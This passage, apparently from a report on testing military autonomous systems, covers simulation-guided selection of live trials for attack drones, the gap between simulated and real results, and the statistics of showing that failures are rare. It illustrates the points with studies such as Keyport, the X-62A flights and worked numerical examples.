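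Random currents and navigation errors blur these boundaries. In experiments by Mullins and colleagues, the search gradually lost its advantage over evenly spread samples as the blur grew. Continuous measures, such as the vehicle's distance from a waypoint, were less affected than a simple pass or fail.

The tool's main public test took place in November 2017 at Keyport, a US Navy site in Washington state. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes how the team chose ten missions to run in the water from about 120,000 simulated ones, which varied in thirteen conditions. The ten formed five pairs, with the two missions in each pair on opposite sides of a predicted boundary. The team could make 24 runs at the range, enough to try each mission twice with four to spare.

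Before going to sea, the team simulated another 2,000 slightly altered versions of each chosen mission. Near three of the five pairs, it found boundaries that the original search had missed, so it prepared spare versions of the two most sensitive pairs, with the missions further apart. The spares proved useful because the tide data were wrong and the vehicle didn't travel at the simulated speed. The dissertation is inconsistent about whether it was faster or slower. In both pairs, the two missions at first ended up on the same side of the boundary, and the team had to alter them to get the predicted contrast.

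The trial is good evidence that a search can find informative missions for a range, but the selection had two gaps. The team left out some intermittent software faults because it didn't have enough time in the water to test them properly. It also planned no runs deep inside the region that the simulation predicted to be safe, so it had little chance of finding a failure there.

### Adaptive stress testing

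In boundary search, testers usually describe a mission by conditions they fix at the start, but some failures depend on the timing of events during the mission. A drone might survive a gust, a loss of satellite navigation and a flash of low sun separately, but not if all three happen within three seconds.

Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences. At each moment of a simulated mission, a program chooses a disturbance, such as the next gust or sensor error. It learns by trial and error, earning a higher score when the mission ends in failure and a lower one when it uses improbable disturbances. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

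maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where s is the state of the simulation at each moment, a is the disturbance, and E is the set of states that count as failures. In other words, the program looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

Suppose the drone has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a gust violent enough to bring it down during a mission. A mild gust, a brief loss of satellite navigation and a flash of sun each have a 1 in 50 chance of happening at the critical moment, and together they would send the drone to the wrong road. If the three events are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 125,000. That is eight times the chance of the violent gust, although none of the three looks dangerous by itself.

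The most likely sequence may still account for a small part of the total risk. A thousand other sequences, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would add up to a chance of 1 in 1,000. Sitorus and colleagues therefore treat finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate as separate tasks. The probabilities also come from the engineers' model of the disturbances. Weather records can support a model of gusts, but engineers have no comparable record of what an enemy will choose.

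*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions, and searched for the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. A variant of the method looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Testers could use it after each software update to find missions that the old version completes but the new one doesn't.

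At first, the method often found failures that no system could have avoided, and kept finding the same types. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search. The program may also need a very large number of simulated missions to learn, which takes a lot of computing in a detailed simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched a crude simulator first and used what they found to guide the search in a detailed one. They needed far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than a direct search did.

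The 2026 system by Sitorus and colleagues steers several ships at once to try to cause a collision with a ship that has collision-avoidance software. Because the system has no access to the software's internal workings, it uses a neural network that retains information from earlier observations. Its score favours courses that intercept the ship and penalises abrupt turns, which keeps the behaviour of the steered ships fairly plausible. The trained program could also be adapted to another version of the collision-avoidance software, which would be useful for testing a drone whose software changes every week. All of these results come from simulated ships.

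### Letting live results guide the search

A failure in the twin may come from an error in the twin, and a mission that looks safe there may fail on the range. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a few expensive tests of the target system to correct many cheap ones, then choose the next expensive test. For missions similar to the one under consideration, their estimate is

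estimated risk = average of (r − βs) + β × (average of further simulated results),

where r is the result expected from the real system, according to a model fitted to the live tests so far, and s is the simulated result for the same mission. The factor β is large when the two tend to rise and fall together. When they are unrelated it is close to zero, and the simulation has almost no influence.

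Suppose r is an average miss of 5 metres and s is an average miss of 3 metres. Further simulated missions nearby miss by 4 metres on average, and β is 0.8. The estimate is then 5 − (0.8 × 3) + (0.8 × 4), or 5.8 metres. Testers would prioritise missions with high estimates, but spread the trials out to avoid repeatedly finding the same failure.

With the same number of tests on the "real" system, this method found up to twice as many failures as random selection and other search methods. But in two of the four tasks, the "real" system was itself a simulation. A third task used recorded images from real roads, and only the fourth, with a four-legged robot, involved moving hardware.

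Testers can also search for harder scenarios during a live trial. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform on which a real self-driving car reacts to virtual traffic. If the car copes well, the software makes the virtual drivers more aggressive. A range could do something similar with a drone and simulated air defences, but it's harder to add simulated objects to the view of a camera pointed at a real field.

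### Programs that write their own scenarios

Like tests to failure, these searches cover only the conditions somebody thought to vary, so they could easily miss something like the F-22's date-line fault. Programs that analyze requirements or code may identify conditions the testers hadn't considered. Schmidt and Guertin report that early AI tools already generate test cases from written requirements.

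*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a system for finding logic flaws in open-source drone autopilots. Its auditor proposes possible flaws, and its tester turns each proposal into a test that a simulator can run. In a sample of 50 proposals, the tester produced a valid test for 36 at the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. Of the other four, three had tests that didn't match the proposed flaw, and one failed because the connection to the simulator timed out. These figures count tests that ran properly, whether or not they confirmed a flaw.

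Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, propose using language models at every stage of testing. A tester would describe a mission in ordinary words, and the system would write the scenario, run it, read the logs and suggest what to try next. For example, if a simulated search-and-rescue drone lost sight of a person near dense foliage during gusts and poor satellite reception, the system might suggest stronger gusts or a different path for the person. This is an early design without test results. Agrawal and colleagues warn that language models may invent explanations or sound too certain about them. They want each explanation to cite specific moments in the log, and each follow-up test to be able to prove the explanation wrong.

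### A worked example with 10,000 simulated missions and 12 flights

Suppose testers vary the jamming from 0 to 40 decibels relative to the satellite signal and cover 0 to 80% of the truck with netting. They can run 10,000 simulated missions and 12 live trials. The numbers here are invented.

They start by spreading 2,000 missions evenly over the whole area. The results suggest that the drone loses the truck half the time when the jamming reaches

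m = 30 − c/4 decibels,

where c is the percentage of the truck under netting. The boundary therefore lies at 30 dB for a bare truck and at 10 dB for one with 80% netting. On either side of it, the failure rate follows the logistic curve from the earlier jamming example, with s = 3 dB. The rate is between 10% and 90% in a band about 13 dB wide, which takes up a third of the area.

The testers run the other 8,000 missions in eight batches, each with 800 missions inside the band and 200 spread over the whole area. In total, about 7,600 of the 10,000 missions lie in the band, compared with 3,300 if the testers had spread them all evenly. The gain is modest because there are only two stresses, and a plain grid would have done nearly as well.

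A few of the scattered missions also fail at about 10 dB with 20% netting, where the curve predicts a failure rate below 1%. According to the logs, the drone switched from satellite to camera navigation and back mid-turn. How often this happens depends on how well the airframe shields the antenna from the jammer when the drone banks, which nobody has measured. The twin gives a failure rate of 1% with weak shielding and 30% with strong shielding, and more simulated missions can't show which is right.

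The testers divide their 12 flights as follows:

| Where they fly | Flights | Jamming and netting | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs across the boundary | 6 | 24 and 36 dB with no netting, 14 and 26 dB with 40%, 4 and 16 dB with 80% | 12% for the milder flight in each pair, 88% for the harsher one |
| Where the model is unsure | 3 | 10 dB with 20% netting | 1% or 30% |
| Deep inside the supposedly safe region | 3 | 0 dB with no netting, 0 dB with 40%, 15 dB with no netting | Below 1% |

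The pairs test whether the twin puts the boundary in the right place. Even if the twin is perfect, the chance that all six flights have the likelier result is only 47%, so one unexpected result is weak evidence against it. If the real drone fails at jamming levels 6 dB lower than the twin predicts, the chance that at least two of the three milder flights fail is 50%, compared with 4% if the twin is right. Putting the two flights in each pair closer together would locate the boundary more precisely, but would also make chance results more common.

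**Flights where the model's prediction is uncertain** can help show whether the shielding is weak or strong, which the twin can't determine. The probability of at least one failure in three flights is 3% with weak shielding and 66% with strong shielding, so even one failure would clearly favor strong shielding. Three successes would be less conclusive, since they would occur 34% of the time even with strong shielding. If the testers can measure the shielding with the drone on a stand, they should do that and use the flights for something else.

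Real flights in the region that the twin predicts is safe can reveal what the twin omits. If it omits something important, such as glare from a wet road, all 10,000 simulated missions omit it too, and no search of the twin will reveal it. These flights are still the hardest to justify to a programme manager, because a trial that the drone seems certain to pass usually teaches testers little.

If the twin is right, all three of these flights will succeed more than 99% of the time, so a single failure would be strong evidence that the twin is missing something. Testers are more likely to find it if they vary things the twin leaves out, such as the model of truck or how wet the ground is. Three successes would not prove the region safe, because a drone that failed there in 20% of missions would still pass all three about half the time.

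It makes sense to fly these three first, because if one fails, the testers can repair the twin and recalculate the boundary before the other nine flights. If the twin's predictions hold, the testers should expect three or four failures in the twelve flights. The division into six, three and three is a judgement, and a team with a new or poorly checked twin should move some flights from the boundary to the safe region.

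### Project Zeus and later programmes

In October 2023, the British Ministry of Defence's *Project Zeus* brought together ten small and medium-sized companies for a three-day demonstration at Radnor Range in Wales that tried to connect a simulated range to a real one. The companies linked the ministry's simulation system, T-MASS, with existing models of particular systems, and built a layered digital copy of the range. The aim was to show how testers could evaluate uncrewed systems in simulated weather, terrain and satellite navigation conditions, then check the results in live trials.

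The ministry lists linking the models quickly among the project's main successes, and says the collaboration also extended the detection ranges of the radar and radio sensors. In its public account, the ministry doesn't say how many live trials took place, how often a system failed, or how closely any simulated result matched a live one. It also doesn't say that the simulation was used to choose the trials. The project is evidence that a government and several companies can connect their models quickly, which is hard to do, but it provides no public evidence that the connected models predict failures.

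The American counterpart is the Joint Digital Autonomy Range. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes it as a reusable collection of AI libraries, validated models and safety monitors, so that each new programme would not have to build its own. Testers would run large batches of simulated missions to select "maximum value" conditions for more realistic tests. If those tests disagreed with the simulations, they would look for the flaw in the model, fix it and run the batch again. The guidebook gives no results from the range and promises more information in later editions. The Keyport trial is older and much smaller than either programme, but its public record is more useful to an outsider because Mullins printed each mission's predicted route beside the route the vehicle took.

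## When does a simulated result hold on the range?

At Keyport, wrong tide data and an error in the vehicle's speed spoiled two of the predicted contrasts. Testers can't tell how often a digital twin is wrong, or in which direction, until they run some of the simulated missions on the range.

### Sources of the sim-to-real gap

The table gives invented examples for the attack drone.

| Source of the gap | Real failure that the twin may not show | Failure that may exist only in the twin |
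|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Dust on the lens hides a truck that the software finds in clean simulated images | The software misses a truck because the simulated netting looks nothing like real netting |
| Contact and airflow | Turbulence behind a row of trees throws the drone off its final dive | The modelled airframe stalls in a turn that the real one can fly |
| Timing | The flight computer overheats, slows down and steers too late | An overloaded simulator delivers camera images late, and the drone misses |
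| Radio propagation | A hillside reflects the jamming onto an antenna that the airframe was shielding | The terrain model lacks a ridge that would block the jammer |
| Behaviour of others | The truck's driver hears the drone and pulls in under some trees | A simulated tractor stays beside the truck for the whole mission and hides it |

Contact between solid objects is particularly hard to simulate. *CoRMA* (2026) compares methods for assembling parts with a robot arm. One of them, FORGE, succeeded almost every time in simulation, but on the real robot it meshed gears in 25.0% of trials and inserted pegs in 12.5%. A drone touches nothing for most of its flight, so its digital twin should match real results more closely, but contact still matters at launch and on impact.

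The interceptor drone that van Hamersveld and colleagues built had trouble in early test flights because its neural network, trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, received only 10 to 20. They also tested the drone against a virtual target, to rule out errors by the camera software, and the drone intercepted it. This was good evidence that the steering still worked outside simulation, but it did not test the camera.

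The flights with the virtual target also exposed a gap in the simulation, which ended each training engagement when the drone reached its target. In the air, the drone flew straight through the virtual target and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back into view. With a real target, an interceptor will need to do this only if it narrowly misses, and its training hasn't prepared it for that.

Some errors appear only when engineers compare simulated and real measurements. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) made this comparison for a self-driving car performing J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. A real car rolls more when it accelerates harder sideways, but the comparison revealed a defect because the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with that relationship.

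The real car reached only 5.6 metres per second, against 12.8 in the simulation. The researchers could still compare the shape of its path directly, but they had to adjust its rate of turn for speed first. Because a failed J-turn can roll the car over, they used the simulation to find the safest places to test. They therefore measured the gap between simulation and reality where the car was least likely to fail. Testers who want to push a drone to failure need to know how large that gap is under the harshest conditions, where they will usually have the least data.

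A cheaper check is to run the same scenario in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three, and treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all of them. This rule removes failures caused by the quirks of one simulator. It can't reveal a failure that none of the three reproduces, and it could discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

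### Four outcomes

Each mission that testers both simulate and fly has one of four outcomes:

| | The drone fails on the range | The drone passes on the range |
|---|---|---|
| **The twin predicts failure** | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| **The twin predicts a pass** | Missed failure | Confirmed pass |

A false alarm wastes a flight and may lead engineers to repair something that works. A missed failure is usually worse, because the army may discover it in use.

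A single disagreement may be due to chance, especially near the failure boundary. Agreement can also be accidental. If the simulated drone loses the truck in the glare and the real one runs out of battery on the way, the table lists a confirmed failure even though the two failures had different causes. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) therefore also compares the stage of the task at which simulated and real trials stop.

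### A worked example with 40 flights

Suppose a team simulates 1,000 missions typical of how the army will use the drone, and the twin predicts failure in 100 of them. The team randomly picks 20 of the predicted failures and 20 of the 900 predicted passes to fly.

| Prediction | Simulated missions | Flown | Failed on the range | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 20 | 12 | 60 |
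| Pass | 900 | 20 | 1 | 45 |

Since 12 of the 20 predicted failures tested were real, about 60 of all 100 probably are. One of the 20 predicted passes tested was a failure, and the same 5% rate across all 900 would mean the twin missed about 45 failures.

The total is 105 failures in 1,000 missions, or 10.5%, and the twin predicted 10%. The two rates are close because the twin's 40 false alarms almost cancel out its 45 missed failures. Comparing only the rates would make the twin look excellent, even though it missed more than two-fifths of the real failures.

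The estimate of 45 depends on a single failed flight. With one failure in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the number of missed failures could be between 1 and 224. Even if that flight had succeeded, the team could not have concluded that the twin missed no failures. A drone with failure rate p passes 20 flights in a row with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The 95% upper bound would therefore be about 125 missed failures, more than all the failures the twin predicted.

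If the team had used all 40 flights to test predicted failures, it would have a better estimate of the false alarms but would know nothing about the missed failures. In principle there could be none of them or 900. Many teams will still be tempted to do this, because a predicted failure makes a more interesting flight and, when it occurs, shows that the simulation was useful.

### Track tests of simulated self-driving failures

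In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of prediction with a self-driving car on a closed track. They built a digital twin of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated the car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe.

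The team then chose seven cases by hand and ran them a total of 23 times with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. The two cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five cases were safe in 14 of 15 runs. The exception was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation of the same case.

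These results support using simulation to choose track tests. If the team had picked cases at random, it would have had to try about 50 to find one that was unsafe even in simulation, and just setting up the track took eight people half a day. The results don't show how many failures the simulation missed. Applying the rate of 1 in 15 to all the cases that were safe in simulation gives about 85 missed failures, over three times as many as the simulation found, but this is probably too high because 10 of the 15 runs used cases deliberately chosen to be close to simulated failures. All five runs of cases that were clearly safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

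The count of unsafe runs also depends on the limit, and would drop from five to two if the limit were 2.2 metres instead of 2.5. The distances are more informative. In five runs of one case, the car's closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 in the simulation.

Some of this variation came from the track equipment, since a member of the team had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate this from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the runs again with the actual timings, five times each. The simulated paths still differed from the real one much more than they differed from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to produce broadly similar behaviour, but not to support guarantees about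 the real car.

The logs suggest that the failures had different causes. The car hit the dummy after its software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the software kept switching between giving way and going first. A simulator that represents sensors badly might still reproduce that switching quite well, because it arises in the planning software.

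### Newer comparisons with drones and robots

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) searched in simulation for faults in the way small drones change flight modes, then tried to reproduce six of them in the field. Four occurred on the real drones, including some that the standard tests had missed. The other two, which involved the virtual fence and the emergency routines, were due to differences between simulation and reality. This matters to range testers, who rely on those functions when a drone gets out of control. The comparison covered only failures that the simulation had predicted, so it can't show which ones the simulation missed.

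In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers who work with industrial robots also found the simulated failures realistic and said they matched ones they had seen on real robots. They still worried about sensor noise, moving objects and the simple shapes of the simulated obstacles. Reproducing a failure that engineers have already seen is weaker evidence for a simulation than predicting a new one, and the engineers' review of the simulated failures can't show which real failures the simulation missed.

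Other studies compare success rates. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) tested a drone on nine manoeuvres, twenty times each in simulation and in reality, and concluded that overall performance was statistically equivalent. But finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. For any single manoeuvre, the gap between 20 successes in simulation and 17 in reality could easily be due to chance, so a test might miss a real drop of 15 percentage points.

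Samples are often smaller still. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control a robot that handles objects, with three trials of each task in simulation and three in reality. Success fell in both settings as the tasks became harder, and the model completed none of the hardest tasks in either. That overall pattern is informative, but the results for individual tasks are not. If the true success rate for a task is 50% in both settings, the two counts will differ 69% of the time. If both counts are zero, the task may simply have been much too hard.

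### The X-62A's move from simulated to real dogfights

The best-known military case of AI moving from simulation to a real aircraft is the X-62A. In August 2020, an AI pilot in DARPA's dogfighting programme beat a human pilot in simulation. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), AI pilots from four developers first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected.

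The AI later flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that officials said it had performed well but declined to say how often it won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, states that its simulated pilots had to win more than 90% of the fights they started from an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. Without the same two figures for the real aircraft, nobody outside the programme can calculate how much performance was lost between simulation and flight.

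Shield AI says that in early flights the AI closed in too aggressively when trying to get a shot with its gun. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The flights had revealed a fault that millions of simulated dogfights a day had not corrected, presumably because the simulation did not penalise it enough.

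The safety pilots' habit of switching off the autonomy when it tried something unfamiliar makes any transfer rate harder to measure, because a dogfight stopped after ten seconds is neither a win nor a loss. The test pilot Greg Search describes the same instinct in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026): to stop when an uncrewed combat aircraft does something surprising, even though the surprise may be a good thing. If testers leave the interrupted runs out of the results, they lose many of the runs in which the AI behaved least like a human pilot.

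In 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on a more specific test of transfer, called Have Remy. They trained AI pilots to evade missiles in simplified simulations with randomly varied physics, hoping that real flight would fall within that variation. The best AI pilots moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five of them flew the X-62A. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and calls the transfer robust.

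The participants who spoke to the magazine Aerospace America agreed that the method had worked. The aircraft mostly behaved as they expected, but it once turned left by banking right and pushing its nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. This is a failure of transfer only if the AI had flown differently in the simulator. Neither account gives the share of test points at which the real flight matched the simulated one, or how close a match had to be. The missiles were also simulated, so the flights tested how the AI handled a real airframe, not whether it could detect a real missile.

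Later tests added a real sensor. In the earlier dogfights, human operators had locked onto the targets while the AI flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, in which the AI used data from an infrared sensor to pursue a real T-38 jet. The company calls the intercepts successful but doesn't say whether other attempts failed or how the same intercepts went in simulation. The X-62A has shown that software trained in simulation can fly a real fighter and handle more of the task with each series of tests, but it has not produced a public figure for how often a simulated result holds in the air.

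### Combining simulated and live results

A twin that is sometimes wrong can still help testers estimate the drone's real failure rate, provided that they measure its errors. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the estimate is

failure rate = average simulated result over all missions + average of (live result − simulated result) over the flown missions.

The first average is precise because it covers many missions, but it contains the twin's errors. The second corrects for those errors but is less precise, because it comes from a few flights. Statisticians developed this approach, called prediction-powered inference, for studies in which a computer model labels a large dataset and people check a small part of it.

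Suppose the team with 1,000 simulated missions, 100 of them predicted failures, draws 40 at random from the whole list. It would expect about 4 predicted failures among them but draws 6. On the range, 7 of the 40 flights fail. From the flights alone, the team would estimate a failure rate of 17.5%. The combined estimate is 10% + (7 − 6)/40, or 12.5%. It is lower because it corrects for the sample, which was unusually difficult according to the simulation.

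Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, and tested two control programs. The saving depended on the correlation between the live and simulated scores for the same object:

| Control program and starting positions | Correlation | Live trials saved |
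|---|---|---|
| Program trained on a single task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same program, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

The last row is the most relevant to weapons. In the three easier positions, the robot did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A drone that is nearly ready for service should also succeed on most missions, so its twin may help least when the army wants a precise failure rate.

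The method helps only if the differences between live and simulated results vary less than the live results do. In the example with 60 confirmed failures, 40 false alarms and 45 missed failures, the variance of the live results is 0.105 × 0.895, or about 0.094. The variance of the differences is about 0.085. Even with unlimited simulation, the twin would therefore reduce the number of live flights needed by only about 10%.

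Testers can improve on this by giving the simulation less weight, with a factor β like the one Parashar and colleagues use. The best value in this example, about 0.55, would save 29% of the flights. But they have to estimate β from the same few flights. Badithela and colleagues warn that control variates, a common way of doing this, can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value more often than they should.

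*Sim2Val* (2025) used control variates on data from self-driving cars and reported a far larger saving in real samples. For one measure, 138 real samples paired with simulated ones gave as precise an answer as 807 real samples alone. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, which a drone twin seems very unlikely to match. The simulator reconstructed scenes from logs of real drives, whereas a twin used to plan a trial has to predict a flight that hasn't happened yet.

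Using a continuous score instead of pass or fail can also reduce the number of flights needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, reports that a difference between two control programs that takes 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scoring may take only 18 with a continuous score. A range team that compares two versions of a drone's software should therefore record how far each strike lands from the aim point, not just whether it hits.

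### Why the live missions have to be drawn at random

The correction is valid only if the flown missions represent all the simulated ones. In the earlier example, the team flew 20 predicted failures and 20 predicted passes, and 13 of the 40 flights failed. If it put those results straight into the formula, it would get

10% + (13 − 20)/40 = −7.5%,

which is impossible for a failure rate. Predicted failures made up half the flights but only a tenth of the missions, so the false alarms counted for far too much.

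The team can easily correct this mistake because it drew the flights at random within each group and knows each group's share of missions. It can calculate the average difference for each group and weight it by that share. The correction is then 0.1 × (0.6 − 1) + 0.9 × (0.05 − 0), or +0.5 percentage points, and the estimate is 10.5%, as before.

This repair doesn't work when testers pick flights by judgement near the failure boundary, because weighting can't account for missions that had no chance of selection. A small error in the boundary's position changes many outcomes near it and hardly any elsewhere, so the average difference there is a poor guide to other missions. The twelve flights planned with the twin in the previous section are therefore a good way to look for the twin's errors, but their results can't be averaged to estimate a failure rate.

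A team that wants to find failures and also check how well its digital twin predicts real flights has to divide its test flights. It can choose some that are likely to reveal failures and pick the rest at random from the full list of candidate flights, even though most of the random ones will probably be uneventful. Engineers should not use the random flights to adjust the twin, because once they have tuned it to reproduce a flight, its agreement with that flight is no longer evidence that it can predict the next one.

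A random draw can also represent only the missions on the list it is drawn from. Badithela and colleagues had to treat about 120 toy kitchen items as representative of all the objects the robot might meet, and they took most of their additional simulated objects from a separate library. An army can use weather records and maps to build a reasonable list of winds, light conditions and terrain. But if the list contains only dry roads, the estimate applies only to dry roads, no matter how many flights the team draws.

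## How many trials does it take to show that a failure is rare?

If a team draws its test flights at random from the missions it expects in service, a few dozen flights without a failure are enough to show that a drone fails in fewer than one mission in twenty. Some failures are so unlikely on any one mission that they probably won't occur in the number of trials a team can afford. Ruling out one of these rare failures can take thousands or millions of flights.

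### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a drone fails each mission with probability p and that the missions are independent. It then passes n missions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this probability is at most 0.05, testers who see n passes can exclude a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

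The 95% means a drone that fails in 1% of missions would get through 299 flights without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time. The probability that this drone's failure rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

The table assumes that a drone costs $50,000, an invented price, and that every trial destroys one, because the drone explodes or crashes whether or not it hits the target.

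| Failure rate to exclude | Trials if none fails | Cost | Trials if one fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $3 million | 93 | $4.7 million |
| 1% | 299 | $15 million | 473 | $24 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $150 million | 4,742 | $237 million |
| One in a million | About 3 million | $150 billion | About 4.7 million | $237 billion |

Recent public trials include barely enough runs for the first row of the table. In the Pentagon's second Gauntlet, each model flew about 81 sorties on average. Even if every sortie had attempted the same task and succeeded, that number would rule out only failure rates above 3.6%.

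Trials that leave the drone intact are much cheaper, but at ten flights a day, 2,995 flights take about ten months and 3 million take over 800 years.

The columns for one failure follow from the same reasoning. Testers can accept one failure in n trials if a drone with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of doing that well:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

One failure therefore raises the number of trials needed by nearly 60%. Testers have to decide in advance whether they will allow it. If they plan 299 flights, see one failure and only then extend the series to 473, a drone with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

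A drone also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails in 0.5% of missions meets a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

A failure often adds more trials than the table shows, because engineers will want to repair the fault. The repaired software is a new version, so its trial count starts at zero.

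If assessors leave the software unchanged after a failure, the failure's effect on their confidence depends on what they believed before the trials. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four sets of prior assumptions about a safety monitor in a self-driving car. All four lead to the same conclusion as long as the monitor makes no mistakes. After one mistake the conclusions differ, and under one set of assumptions no number of later successes can restore the assessor's confidence. This happens when the assessor had considered only two possibilities, that the monitor was perfect or that it was not good enough.

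### Missing conditions and shared weather

The rule applies only to the conditions from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose they fly 299 perfect missions around midday, but a tenth of the army's missions will take place in low sun. The flights exclude a failure rate above 1% for the midday missions and provide no direct evidence about the others. In the worst case, the drone fails in all of those, and the upper limit for its overall failure rate is

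0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on AI in the US Air Force, says that AI models in service are certain to meet conditions that were missing from their training data. The people who choose the trials are likely to overlook some of the same conditions.

Flights also aren't independent if they share the same weather. Suppose the drone always loses its target in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on 5% of days and lasts all day. A team that flies ten missions a day for 30 days has a 21% chance of never meeting the haze. It would then report 300 successes in a row for a drone that fails in 5% of missions. If the flights were independent, the chance of this would be about one in five million. For faults that depend on the weather, the team has effectively run only 30 trials.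 Spreading the same flights over more days, seasons and places would make them much better evidence.

### Updates and reliability growth

A count of successful flights applies only to the software version tested. If developers release an update every week and testers can fly only 20 times a week, no version will reach the 59 flights in the first row of the table.

Earlier flights can still count as evidence after an update. If engineers change only the format of the drone's status reports, and can show that the change affects nothing else, most of the old evidence still applies. This is much harder to show after they retrain a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any image.

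Some systems might change between tests and combat even if nobody updates them. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that keeps learning in service. After getting stuck on fallen branches, it might start to avoid all brown surfaces, and nobody might notice until it refused to cross a brown field. The department warns that test results describe such a system only as it was when tested.

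Engineers have long used reliability growth models to try to combine evidence from successive versions of a system. They record how the failure rate falls with each repair, fit a curve and use it to predict the failure rate of the latest version. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether this could work for software such as aircraft controls. Their standard was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy of such a system until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

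Growth models didn't solve the problem. In one example, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This prediction assumes the trend holds far beyond the data. Safety engineers still face this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

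Small attack drones don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns extremely low failure rates, and they accept that engineers can measure higher ones. A drone that fails in 1% of half-hour missions has a failure rate of about 2% per hour, well inside the range they call low reliability. Their paper therefore doesn't cast doubt on the first rows of the table, but it gives strong reason to distrust any claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate based on a few hundred flights and a fitted curve.

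### One version of the software in every drone

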